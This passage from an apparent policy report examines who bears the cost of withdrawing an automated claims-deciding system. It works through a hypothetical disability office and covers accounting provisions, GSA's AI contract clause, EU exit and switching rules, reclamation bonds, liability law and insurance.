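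| | Year 1 | Each of years 2–5 | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of ten reviewers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Subscription | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Redundancy pay | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Training and data conversion | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| The office's own software | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Total | 1.80 | 1.05 | 6.00 |
| Saving compared with 60 reviewers | 1.20 | 1.95 | 9.00 |

The office spreads the cost of its own software over the five years in which it expects to use it, which accountants call capitalising. According to EY (2025), a revised American rule on this, ASU 2025-06, applies to financial years that begin after 15 December 2027, though companies may adopt it earlier. KPMG's *FASB issues ASU* (2025) explains that the types of cost a company can capitalise stay the same, so training and data conversion still count as expenses straight away. RSM's *FASB modernizes the accounting for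 internal-use software costs* (2025) adds that a company can't start capitalising while there is significant uncertainty about the development, such as when the software has novel or unproven functions. A company that builds an untested AI system may therefore have to report more of the cost early. The rule covers uncertainty about whether the software will work, but not what the company would do without it.

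The table leaves out the loss of fifty trained reviewers. Under IAS 38, the international standard on intangible assets, an organisation can record an asset only if it controls the benefits, and an employer rarely has enough control over its staff, who can resign. The employer therefore treats training as an expense and has nothing to write off when trained people leave. If the office could have recorded the fifty reviewers' training as an asset worth, say, £1.5 million, writing it off when they were dismissed would have turned the first year's saving of £1.2 million into a loss of £300,000.

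There is a good reason for the rule, since managers could otherwise make a weak company look rich by overvaluing its staff. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) is reviewing how companies account for intangible assets, and the project was on its agenda in May (IASB, 2026).

The cost of hiring and training new reviewers is missing too. An organisation can set aside an amount in its accounts for a future payment, called a provision, only if it meets the conditions in another standard, IAS 37. According to a summary by ICAEW, an institute of chartered accountants, a past event must have created a present obligation, payment must be probable, and the organisation must be able to estimate the amount reliably. The obligation can be legal or "constructive", meaning that the organisation has led others to expect that it will pay. The office can't record a provision for new reviewers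 because it has no obligation to anyone to hire them. It does record redundancy pay for its current reviewers once it has committed itself to dismissing them, even if they have not left yet, because it then owes them that money.

If the office withdraws the system after two years, its accounts will already have shown savings of £3.15 million. Its £4 million share of the reversal cost appears as spending from the third year on, when a different manager may be in charge. The claimants' £24 million never appears in the accounts unless they win compensation.

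The IASB is revising IAS 37, but not in a way that would change this. In November 2024 it proposed to split the present-obligation test into three conditions. The organisation must have an obligation, the obligation must be to transfer something of value, and it must result from a past event. The office would fail the first condition because it has no obligation to rebuild its team. The IASB expects companies to record some provisions earlier under the proposal. *Provisions—Targeted Improvements*, an IASB staff paper, notes that the board tentatively decided in February 2026 to add to the past-event condition. On 18 November the IASB (2026) was still making tentative decisions about how companies would switch to the new rules.

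### What the owner of a power plant has to record

The Accountant notes that the IASB's proposals matter to companies that will have to dismantle long-lived assets. Suppose a power plant costs £100 million to build, and the law requires the owner to dismantle it after 25 years for £30 million. At a discount rate of 4%, the owner has to record a provision, in millions of pounds, of

$$\frac{30}{1.04^{25}} \approx 11.25.$$

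On the day the plant is finished, the owner records the plant's cost as a debit and records the amounts already paid and still owed for it as credits.

| £ million | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 111.25 | |
| Cash | | 100.00 |
| Provision for dismantling | | 11.25 |

The owner then spreads £111.25 million over the plant's life, at £4.45 million a year instead of £4 million. It also adds 4% to the provision each year, starting with £450,000, until the provision reaches £30 million. First-year profit is £900,000 lower than it would be without the duty to dismantle the plant, although the work is 25 years away. A mine's owner makes the same kind of entry for damage it has to repair from the start.

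The provision is only a figure in the accounts, so the owner may still lack the cash to pay for the undoing unless somebody demands a financial guarantee. But the provision lets investors and managers see the cost before anyone decides how to spend the profit.

### Bringing the cost of going back into the accounts

The IASB's current proposals do not cover lost staff or skills. Governments and standard-setters could extend existing practice, for example with a legal duty to restore a function.

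The wording of such a duty would matter a great deal. In one of the examples that accompany IAS 37, an airline must by law overhaul its aircraft every three years, but it records no provision for the next overhaul because it could avoid the cost by selling the aircraft. A duty to rebuild the team only if the system fails would probably not lead to a provision either. A power plant's owner knows that the plant will close, but with a one-in-five chance that the system is withdrawn, payment is not probable, and the office would at most mention the possibility in a note to its accounts.

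The law could instead require the office to be able to decide claims without the vendor on the day the first contract ends, whether or not it renews. Suppose the office dismisses fifty reviewers at the start, and restoring that ability in five years would cost £4 million. Discounted at 4%, the provision it would have to record is £3.29 million. Counting all of this as an expense at once would turn the first year's saving of £1.2 million into a loss of about £2.2 million. The office would still save £5 million over five years, so it might well go ahead. But its manager would have to explain the loss in the year the reviewers left, and would have a reason to ask whether it would cost less to keep some of them deciding claims. An office that kept enough reviewers would have nothing to restore, so it would record no provision.

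Disclosure would be easier to introduce. Each organisation could list the important functions that it can't run without an automated system, how long it would take to restore them and who would lose service in the meantime. For example, the office would report that it has ten reviewers for work that needs 60, and that rebuilding the team would take nine months and delay 12,000 claims. An auditor could check the number of reviewers in an afternoon. But disclosure wouldn't change the reported saving, and people might not read a long list of standard warnings.

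Public bodies could also add a line for reversal costs to their budgets. When the finance department takes the expected £2 million a year out of the office's budget, it could put some of it in a reserve. At a one-in-five chance of withdrawal, the office's expected share is £800,000. A reserve shared by many offices would be cheaper than separate reserves of £4 million each, as long as the offices didn't all buy the same faulty system. The budget could list the claimants' expected loss of £4.8 million next to the reserve, so that the people who approve the purchase see both.

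### Soft estimates and other people's losses

Nobody knows exactly what it would cost to rebuild a team, so managers can skew the estimate. A manager who already expects a bad year might record far too large a provision, then reduce it later to make subsequent years look better. Accountants call this a "big bath", and IAS 37 restricts provisions partly to prevent it. A manager who wants a purchase to go ahead might instead understate the cost by assuming that former staff will readily come back.

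Provisions for power plants are also uncertain. The £30 million bill in the example gives a provision of £18.3 million at a discount rate of 2% but only £7.0 million at 6%, which is one reason the IASB wants to standardise the rate. Over five years the rate matters much less, and the office's main uncertainty is the cost itself. The office could narrow the range by recording how long each new reviewer takes to train. But if reasonable estimates range from £2 million to £10 million, a provision might mislead more than it informs, and it would be better to disclose the number of reviewers.

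A more basic objection is that accounts are meant to report what an organisation owns and owes, not everything its decisions cost society. Lenders and investors rely on them to judge whether it can pay its debts. If the office recorded the claimants' £24 million in losses as a debt when no law required it to pay, its accounts would be wrong. This objection seems right, and it limits what accounting reform can do for claimants, because an accountant can record their losses as a liability only after a law or a court has made the office responsible for them.

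## Purchasing rules that keep a way out

The disability office has the most bargaining power just before it signs the contract. Several vendors are still competing for the work, all 60 reviewers still work at the office, and the winning vendor gives up little by promising to help with a later exit. Some governments now require such promises. Most of their rules cover data and contract terms, which account for a small part of the office's £28 million reversal cost. Few cover the people who would take the work back.

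### Getting the files out

Memorandum M-25-22, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, directs US agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI. These protections include knowledge transfer, portable data and models, clear licences and transparent prices. The memorandum leaves the contract wording to agencies. GSA, which negotiated the one-dollar AI deals, wrote its clause, 552.239-7001, in 2026. The clause went through two drafts before it took effect on 19 October.

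The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required vendors to let agencies export everything in open formats, complete enough to rebuild in another system. It would also have given the government ownership of "custom developments", which include workflows and tuned models made for the government. According to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the milder June draft accepted any open or standard format, but still required vendors to supply migration tools and barred them from adding charges that materially hindered a move.

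The Coalition, which represents government contractors, called the ban on extra charges commercially unreasonable. It also feared that a literal reading would force companies to take their platforms apart and disclose trade secrets. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, added that customers may be unable to move a whole online service elsewhere and have it work smoothly.

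Portability can save only part of the cost of switching. Converting the files accounts for £150,000 of the disability office's £1 million switching cost. A good export rule would save most of that and perhaps some of the £200,000 for reconnecting other departments. The prompts would transfer intact, but the office would still have to rewrite them.

The European Union's Data Act goes further on timing and charges. Since September 2025, its rules have covered cloud services, a category that includes most hosted AI systems. A vendor can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and then has 30 days to complete the move while keeping the service running. If 30 days is not technically feasible, the vendor can take up to seven months. The customer can also extend the period once, which would help an office that needs six months for security checks. From 12 January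 2027, vendors may not charge for switching, although they may still impose penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early.

Services built mainly for one customer are exempt from the ban on switching charges. A claims system with enough custom features might therefore be exempt, and such systems are probably among the hardest to leave. The Act also covers a move back to the customer's own computers, so an office could recover its files to decide claims by hand, but it would have only ten reviewers to do so.

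### Time to test a replacement model

A vendor can force a change on a buyer that wants to stay, usually by retiring the model. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that on 30 September Anthropic told developers it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet on 30 November, 61 days later. OpenAI had scheduled a model evaluation tool to close the same day, so a customer relying on both would have had to rebuild its tests while using them.

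Under GSA's final clause, a vendor must make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new models side by side before it withdraws the old one. The overlap is at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If the vendor identifies a change that makes the system materially less accurate or weakens its safeguards, it must also report the change within seven days. The system may have been deciding claims badly for months before the vendor notices.

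Thirty days is enough for an office that has kept a set of past claims with checked answers. It can run the new model on all of them in a few days and spend the rest of the month examining the claims where the model's answer differs from the checked one. An office without such a set would have to assemble one first, and the people best able to check the answers may have left. Zava advises private buyers to copy the clause, but says an evaluation window is useless to a buyer without its own test suite.

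The protection is weaker when the vendor has built its product on another company's model. The vendor must pass on the retirement notice within five business days and use best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. The Coalition pointed out that such vendors often learn of a change only from the developer's published release notes.

Models that anyone can download are one of the better protections against lock-in, because an agency can keep running its copy after the developer stops supporting it. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that more than 230 companies made a similar argument in a July letter. Nvidia warned that GSA's June draft clause, which was meant partly to prevent lock-in, would shut these models out of government work, since their publishers have no contract with the government and could not accept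 the duties that the draft passed down to them. GSA later limited those duties to subcontractors that handle government data.

The final clause requires vendors to permanently delete government data and custom developments, including tuned models and search indexes, when a contract ends, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. This protects privacy, but an agency that has not exported and tested its copies before the deletion loses anything it missed.

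### A right to suspend, and a quarter of the order

GSA's clause also deals with the moment when an agency wants to stop. Its terms changed considerably over seven months.

| Version | Agency may suspend the system | Vendor pays decommissioning costs |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, March 2026 | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | All reasonable costs, if the agency ends the contract because the vendor breached the "unbiased AI principles" |
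| Second draft, June 2026 | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Up to a cap, and only if the vendor fails to correct the breach after written notice |
| Final clause, October 2026 | At any time | Up to 25% of the affected order, after termination for cause |

The unbiased AI principles come from a 2025 executive order and require a model to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the first draft of GSA's contract clause, a vendor that breached them faced an uncapped bill and had no right to a warning. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes substantial industry resistance, after which GSA added a cap, written notice and a duty to explain its reasons.

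In July the Business Software Alliance asked GSA to remove the liability altogether, calling it "an unreasonable cost-shifting mechanism". Its best argument was that the government could judge neutrality with benchmarks it did not have to publish in advance, so a vendor could neither prepare for the test nor estimate its chance of failing. GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. It then dropped most of the language about unbiased principles but kept the liability and set the ceiling at 25%, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The ceiling lets vendors predict the most they could owe.

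If the disability office had bought its system on these terms, with one order for all five years, the order would be worth £2.5 million and the vendor would owe at most £625,000. The £28 million would then divide as follows.

| Who pays | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | £0.625m | 2% |
| Office, and so taxpayers | £3.375m | 12% |
| Claimants | £24m | 86% |

Even this overstates the protection the clause gives. It assumes that "decommissioning" includes recruiting and training reviewers, but the first draft did not define the word, and a vendor would surely argue that it means removing software. If the office ordered one year at a time, the cap would fall to £125,000. On an order priced at one dollar, like those of 2025, it would be 25 cents. Because the cap depends on the price of the system, the vendor's liability is smallest where a low initial price did most to attract the buyer.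 The vendor would owe nothing under this clause if the office withdrew a system that met its contract but turned out to be wrong for the job.

The right to suspend could be worth more than the money, because the harm to wrongly refused claimants grows every week the system runs. But the office receives about 770 claims a week and its ten reviewers can decide about 130, so suspending the system would add roughly 640 claims a week to the backlog until the office found more people. The vendor knows that a manager who expects this backlog will hesitate to suspend the system.

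The clause covers only purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Robodebt ran on ordinary software, so the clause would not have applied to a scheme like it.

Older contracts may be left out as well. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a policy change that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) requires new solicitations to include such changes from the effective date. Officials may add them to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", meaning the vendor gets something in return. Agencies already locked in would therefore have to bargain, from their weakest position, for the right to leave.

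A claimant whose benefits stopped gets no payment under the clause, because it sets out what a vendor owes an agency and the claimant is not a party to it.

### Exit plans that somebody has tested

Since January 2025, Article 28 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and most other financial companies to have an exit strategy for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming the continuity and quality of its service to clients. It has to identify alternatives and write a transition plan for moving the service and its data to another provider or back in-house. The plans must be documented, "sufficiently tested" and reviewed periodically.

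DORA addresses more of the problems of reversing automation than a portability rule does, because it covers harm to clients and whether the function can continue, as well as whether the data can move. But it does not prescribe how to test a plan. A bank might gather managers to talk through the loss of its AI vendor, or it might run part of its lending for a day without the vendor. The discussion takes an afternoon and will find gaps such as missing phone numbers, but only the trial run would show if staff had forgotten how to assess a loan.

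A move to a new system can fail even when the data arrives safely. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved from the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. The data transferred successfully, but the platform broke down at once. All of TSB's branches and many of its 5.2 million customers had problems, and the bank took until December to return to normal. Britain's two main financial regulators fined it £48.65 million in 2022 for failures that included poor management of its technology supplier. TSB also paid customers £32.7 million in redress. These problems followed years of planning and preparation, and a firm that leaves a failing AI vendor may have only weeks.

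Many exit plans may depend on the same few alternatives. In November 2025 EU supervisors published a list of technology providers they consider critical to the financial sector, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. If one large provider failed, hundreds of firms would turn to the others at the same time. Their exit plans might fail even if each had passed its own test, because a single firm cannot test what happens when other firms leave too.

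Since March 2025, Britain has required banks and other large financial firms to keep their important services within a limit called an impact tolerance, even during a severe but plausible disruption. A service is important if losing it could cause intolerable harm to clients or threaten the financial system. For the disability office, such a limit might be that no claimant waits more than fifteen weeks, whatever happens to the software. The office could not meet that limit with ten reviewers, and it would have to discover this before a failure. A claimant still couldn't sue over a missed drill, but the standard would at least measure the claimants' loss.

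### Adding the cost of leaving to a bid

Article 68 of the EU's procurement directive, 2014/24/EU, lets public buyers compare bids by life-cycle cost. They may count the costs of purchase, use, maintenance and end of life that the buyer or other users bear. They may also count environmental harm if they can determine and verify its monetary value. The method must be objective and open to all bidders, and an ordinarily diligent company must be able to supply the data with reasonable effort.

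A 2009 EU directive gave vehicle buyers a ready-made method for counting the cost of emissions. It priced carbon dioxide at €30 to €40 a tonne and assumed that a bus would travel 800,000 kilometres. A bus that emitted one kilogram per kilometre would emit 800 tonnes over its life, so the method added €24,000 to €32,000 to its price when buyers compared bids. Buyers didn't pay this sum, but it could change which bus they chose. In 2019 the EU replaced the method with minimum shares of clean vehicles, which are easier to check.

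Article 68 as it stands would cover part of a reversal cost. The disability office could plausibly treat its own £4 million as an end-of-life cost. The claimants' £24 million is harder to include, because the only outside harm the article expressly covers is environmental. Someone could argue that claimants are "other users" of the system, though a losing bidder would probably challenge that. This matters because the safer vendor won the office's tender only when the claimants' losses were counted. The European Commission scheduled a revision of the procurement directives for 2026, which could let buyers count other measurable harm to the public alongside emissions.

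The calculation could resemble the one for buses. Nine months of disruption cost claimants £24 million, or about £2.67 million a month. If the chance of withdrawal were one in five, the buyer would add £533,000 to a bid's price, for comparison, for each month the bidder needs to hand the work back. That would add £4.8 million for a bidder that needs nine months and £1.6 million for one that needs three.

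A laboratory can measure a bus's exhaust emissions, but recovery time is a forecast that depends on the office's own staffing as much as on the vendor. Bidders would also have an incentive to promise three months. The office could limit the charge to things a bidder controls, such as the file format and paid practice for former reviewers, then hold back part of the fee until a drill confirmed the promise. A buyer unwilling to put a price on claimants' waiting could award quality points for the same things, although in the tender described earlier those points would need heavy weighting to beat a lower price.

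### Keeping people who can do the work

Rules that preserve human skill are common where a failure can kill many people. In the United States, nuclear power plant operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence. Those who fall short must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning. A plant with one running reactor must have at least four licensed operators on site, two of them senior. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and their training includes flying by hand with faulty speed readings. These rules are consistent with Bainbridge's point in 1983 that skill fades without use.

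Under the nuclear rule, each of the office's fifty departing reviewers would practise for 28 days a year, or 1,400 days in total. At their old salaries, that costs about £320,000 a year and £1.6 million over five years, roughly a sixth of the office's saving. Suppose the practice cut the reversal cost from £28 million to £9.5 million, as the safer vendor's thirty practised reviewers would have done. With a one-in-five chance of withdrawal, the expected benefit to everyone is £3.7 million, more than twice the cost. The office's share is only £500,000, so it will not pay for the practice unless a rule requires it to.

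The practice would also let the office check the system's accuracy continuously, provided it chose the claims at random and hid the system's answers until the reviewers had finished. In 1,400 days the reviewers would decide about 4,200 claims, a tenth of the year's total. An illness that accounts for one claim in 200 would appear among them about 21 times a year, often enough to expose a system that refused every such claimant. The office would have found its problem in the first year instead of the third.

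Keeping former reviewers available is harder than paying them. They take other jobs, and a new employer may not release them for seven days a quarter, let alone for months during an emergency. Nuclear operators stay in practice because they still work at the plant. The office could come closest to this by moving reviewers to other posts in the same public body and recalling them for practice. This would reduce the saving unless those posts were vacant anyway, because the reviewers would stay on the payroll.

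A cheaper rule would forbid staff cuts until the system has passed an acceptance test on live work. Keeping the fifty reviewers for three months costs £625,000 in salaries, and in that time they could decide 10,000 claims alongside the software. Canada cut staff first when it introduced Phoenix, which would have failed such a test because functions were missing.

But Phoenix's executives also cancelled a trial to protect the launch date, so an acceptance rule needs someone outside the project to decide whether the system has passed. Next year's budget must also allow for a failure, because if it already assumes the savings, the outside examiner will be under the same pressure as everyone else.

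Staged pilots spread the risk in a similar way. The office could automate one region or one type of claim, keep the other reviewers at work, and expand only when the results met a standard set in advance. For most of the rollout, it could return to human review within days. The savings would come more slowly, and claimants in the last regions would wait longest for any improvement.

### Who checks

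A contract can promise all of this without anyone finding out whether the promises are kept. Under GSA's final clause, the main vendor shows compliance through its contracts with subcontractors, their signed statements and records of its own checks on them, so most of the evidence comes from the companies whose conduct is in question. The vendor must also report a material violation within 72 hours, but it can only report violations it has noticed.

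The Business Software Alliance asked GSA to require even less proof of proper checks. Vendors could rely on existing security certificates, published terms of service and written assurances unless they actually knew that something was wrong. That may be the only affordable approach for a vendor with hundreds of suppliers, but it also rewards vendors that don't look closely.

The clause does give agencies one independent source of evidence by letting them run their own automated tests on the system as their staff use it. Vendors must make best efforts to supply the tools, though the Alliance had objected that many contractors lack the technical ability to do so. Zava suggests settling the question during the pilot by asking for results instead of assurances, such as a successor model the buyer can call, a completed test on the live system and a sample deletion record. A buyer could also export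 1,000 files and have its own staff open them without the vendor's software. Each check takes days at most and can reveal a failure before the buyer depends on the vendor.

Nobody can yet judge the clause by its results. By early December it had been in force for less than seven weeks, and GSA had not planned to add it to its main schedule contracts until November. The 25% cap will matter only after an agency terminates an order for cause. Agencies may rarely do that, because a vendor accused of a breach has good reason to contest it, and the agency can avoid that dispute by no longer ordering from the vendor.

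An agency's readiness gets less attention than the vendor's. GSA's clause can require a vendor to hand over files without requiring the agency to keep staff who can use them. Financial supervisors can ask a bank for its exit plan and fine it if the plan is bad. The disability office has no such supervisor, and the department above it has already counted the savings from automation.

### Vendors that stay away

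Vendors mainly warn that strict terms will leave the government with fewer suppliers. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the June draft, arguing that its duties were incompatible with normal commercial practice, and some companies said they might sell to agencies through other channels. After GSA softened the clause, the Alliance for Digital Innovation still believed that parts of it "could hamper technology companies from participating", according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. These companies want lighter duties, so they had good reason to make such predictions whether or not they meant to leave.

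Small vendors have the stronger case. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* argued that the first draft could affect small businesses most. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers, export tools and audit records over many contracts, while a start-up may have only one. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, asked GSA to phase in the clause and reduce the compliance burden.

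The cap partly addresses this concern. Suppose a vendor sees a 5% chance that the office will terminate its £2.5 million order for cause. With liability capped at £625,000, the expected cost is about £31,000, or 1.25% of the order, which the vendor can add to its price. If the vendor owed the office's full £4 million, the expected cost would be £200,000, or 8%. A large vendor could still absorb that, but a start-up with £1 million in the bank could not pay a £4 million bill, whatever it charged for the order. It would either not bid, or bid and go bankrupt if the office terminated the order, leaving the office to pay.

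Losing small vendors would weaken the exit rules, because the right to take files to another vendor is valuable only if another vendor exists. GSA could limit that risk by requiring less paperwork from smaller vendors while keeping the duties that make leaving possible. A new company can provide a working export without much difficulty if it designs its product around one from the start. Doing so is much harder for an established platform that has spent years making its parts depend on each other.

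## Making the buyer or vendor pay for reversal

A contract between an office and its vendor gives claimants no right to payment, and it can't make a bankrupt vendor pay the office. Governments have four main ways to change who pays: demanding a financial guarantee before a system starts, letting injured people sue, requiring insurance, and charging operators for each task they automate.

| | Who pays | When | On what evidence | If the payer is insolvent or the harm exceeds its assets |
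|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Whoever posts it | Before the system starts | An estimate of the worst case | The money is there, up to the amount posted |
| Liability | Whoever a court holds responsible | Often years after the harm | Proof of the harm and its cause | Victims bear the rest |
| Insurance | The insurer, funded by premiums | Premiums first, claims later | The insurer's estimate, then proof of a covered loss | The insurer pays, up to the policy limit |
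| Charge per task | The operator | As it automates | A count of tasks and an estimate of average harm | The government has its money, but victims may not get it |

### Paying for the worst case in advance

*A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposed guarantees for activities that might damage the environment in ways nobody could yet predict. In the version described in *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty* (Costanza and Cornwell, 1992), a company pays for the damage it is known to cause and also deposits a bond equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might cause later. The deposit earns interest, and the company gets parts of it back as it shows that the worst damage has not happened or would be less serious than feared. If damage does occur, the bond pays for repairs and possibly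 for compensation.

The company has the burden of proof, so it gains from research that settles the question. In a lawsuit, the company would often gain from doubt, because the victim has to prove the case.

A company can also pay a surety, a firm that promises to pay if the company doesn't. Costanza and Cornwell put the usual price at 1% to 5% of the guaranteed amount. They accepted that bonds would favour large companies, and thought this was right because a business that can't cover the damage it might cause shouldn't leave the public to pay for it. Favouring large companies is harder to accept with AI vendors, since an office that wants to leave one vendor needs others to choose from.

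### Coal mines whose owners did not clean up

Under a 1977 law, American coal companies must restore the land they mine. Before they start, they generally have to provide enough security for the government to do the work if they don't. According to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), companies forfeited more than 450 of these guarantees between July 2007 and June 2016. The money was enough in about 52% of cases and too little in 22%. In the other 26%, officials had not yet worked out whether it would be enough. Among the cases with an answer, then, about three in ten fell short. (The figures leave out shared bond pools, in which each company may post less than the full cost.)

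Officials gave GAO several reasons for the shortfalls. Some companies had not followed the mining plan on which officials based the guarantee, and some mines polluted water in ways officials had not allowed for in the estimate. Officials can ask for more money when an estimate rises, but by then the company may be in trouble. In Utah they asked one company for $195,000 on top of an existing $445,000. The company had already stopped mining and filed for bankruptcy, and it never paid.

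The kind of guarantee also matters. In 2017, 12% of the $10.2 billion that officials held was in "self-bonds", in which a company promises to pay from its own funds. Three of the largest American coal companies had filed for bankruptcy in the previous two years. GAO recommended that Congress consider abolishing self-bonds, but Congress had not done so by February 2026.

Outside guarantors can fail as well. Six surety companies became insolvent between 1985 and 1987, and mines had to replace about 1,300 bonds worth some $50 million, according to GAO's *The Availability of Reclamation Bonds for Surface Coal Mining* (1989).

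Pennsylvania also uses trust funds for mines with polluted water. In July 2026, its fully funded trusts held $356.9 million against a target of $276.6 million (Pennsylvania DEP, 2026). Seven partly funded trusts held $56.9 million against a target of $125 million. In 2015, the partly funded trusts also had about half of what they needed, which suggests that the rest is hard to collect later.

This record is mixed, but in at least half of the forfeited cases the guarantee covered the whole job after the company failed to do it. Boyd, who reviewed American assurance rules more widely, concluded that despite their faults they significantly improve both deterrence and cost recovery.

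### A bond for the disability office

On the figures used so far, the disability office's bond would be £28 million, covering the office's own £4 million and the claimants' £24 million. The worst case would cost more, since recruitment might take eighteen months instead of nine.

Suppose a surety charges 3% of the bond a year. The office then pays £840,000 a year, which is 42% of its annual saving. If it keeps its former reviewers in practice and shows in a drill that they can take the work back in three months, the reversal cost falls to £9.5 million and the fee to £285,000. The lower fee saves the office £555,000 a year, while keeping the reviewers in practice costs about £320,000. A bond could therefore give the office a reason to keep its fallback, provided that the surety charges more than about 1.7% and that the bond is reduced after a successful drill.

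The vendor controls the file format and the office controls the staff, so each should guarantee the part of the reversal it controls. A public office is unlikely to go bankrupt, so the main benefit of its bond is that the office sees the cost in this year's budget. A bond from a private operator or vendor also protects claimants if that company goes bankrupt.

If the office forfeits £28 million by withdrawing the system, the bond could do harm by giving it a strong reason to keep a faulty system running. The bond should therefore also pay for harm done while the system operates. An outside examiner could re-decide a random sample of refused claims each month, and if they found a fault, the bond would pay everyone affected. Wrong refusals are much harder to see than unrestored land, so this bond would need more inspection than a mining bond does.

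*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) identifies moral hazard, shortage of cash and legal restrictions as the main limits on bonding schemes. Shortage of cash would be the obvious limit for a small vendor. Moral hazard could also affect the government, because officials who keep forfeited money have a reason to find fault.

### Why victims often can't collect

Holding the buyer or vendor liable requires no deposit, so it costs careful operators little. But contracts often leave losses with the customer. For example, ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes its clients bear the losses its AI agent causes.

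People without a contract usually have to prove negligence. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and that under current American law, not deploying the system doesn't count as one. A wrongly refused claimant would have to show which test the vendor should have run, using records that the vendor holds. English and American courts also generally refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, such as rent that a claimant couldn't pay.

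The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, removes some of these obstacles. It applies to products, including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Victims must prove that a product was defective and caused their damage, but not that anyone was careless. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. Manufacturers can try to rebut these presumptions, but they can't use a contract to escape liability to the victim. An organisation that develops software for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

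The directive covers only death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property that people don't use solely for work; and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. If the disability office were in the EU, a wrongly refused claimant who fell £2,000 behind with the rent could not claim that money under the directive. One who became clinically depressed might be able to claim for the illness and for earnings lost because of it. She would still have to convince a court that the software was defective, which the directive defines as lacking the safety that people are entitled to expect. The office could claim nothing towards the cost of new reviewers, because only individuals can claim.

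If the manufacturer is insolvent, the directive allows EU countries to pay victims from a compensation scheme, preferably one that taxpayers don't fund, but it doesn't require them to have one.

The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022, which would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over bringing it back. Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm in the same way as the maker of a phone charger that explodes. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules. The AI Act mostly sets out what companies must do before and during use, so it does little to help claimants recover money they have already lost.

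### Damages for a disaster that has not happened

A company can't pay more than it has, so any harm beyond that amount costs it nothing. Weil makes this argument about AI disasters that could kill a million people, in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, but it also applies to a common fault in an ordinary product.

Suppose a vendor with £600 million in assets sells the same system to 200 offices, and reversing it would cost £28 million per office. If all 200 have to withdraw it at once, the total is £5.6 billion, which is £5 billion more than the vendor can pay. If the chance of such a failure is 1%, the vendor is ignoring an expected loss of £50 million.

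Weil proposes to charge for that loss early, through punitive damages, which courts add to ordinary compensation. When a smaller failure of a related kind occurs, the court would add a sum for the disaster that might have happened. In a simplified version,

$$D=\frac{qH}{m},$$

where *q* is the chance of the disaster, *H* the part of the harm that nobody could collect, and *m* the chance of a smaller related failure that leads to a successful claim. If *m* is 20%, a vendor whose system fails at a single office would owe £250 million in punitive damages. It could pay that, and its expected bill would be the missing £50 million. Weil would reduce the sum if the precautions that prevent the small failure would do little to prevent the large one.

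American law would first have to change substantially. Courts now award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. He thinks legislation is the more likely route. A court would also have to estimate *q* for an event that has never happened, and a tenfold error in *q* makes the damages ten times too large or too small.

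Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI directly. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the main problem, risk to outsiders. But he concedes that liability works badly if the worst disasters come without smaller failures first, and that companies might work hard to eliminate the small failures while doing little to prevent a large one. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he adds that courts could not sensibly hold a leading laboratory liable for harm that resulted from rivals speeding up to catch it.

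### What insurers will cover

Insurance could help with harm that exceeds a company's assets, and an insurer has its own money at stake when it decides whether a system is safe enough to cover. Weil would require developers of advanced AI to carry more insurance as their systems become more capable of harm.

Many insurers, however, have been moving away from covering AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that insurers including Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Since January 2026 insurers have been able to use standard wording that removes generative AI from general liability cover. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, see such exclusions as a sign of how uncertain and disputed the risks are.

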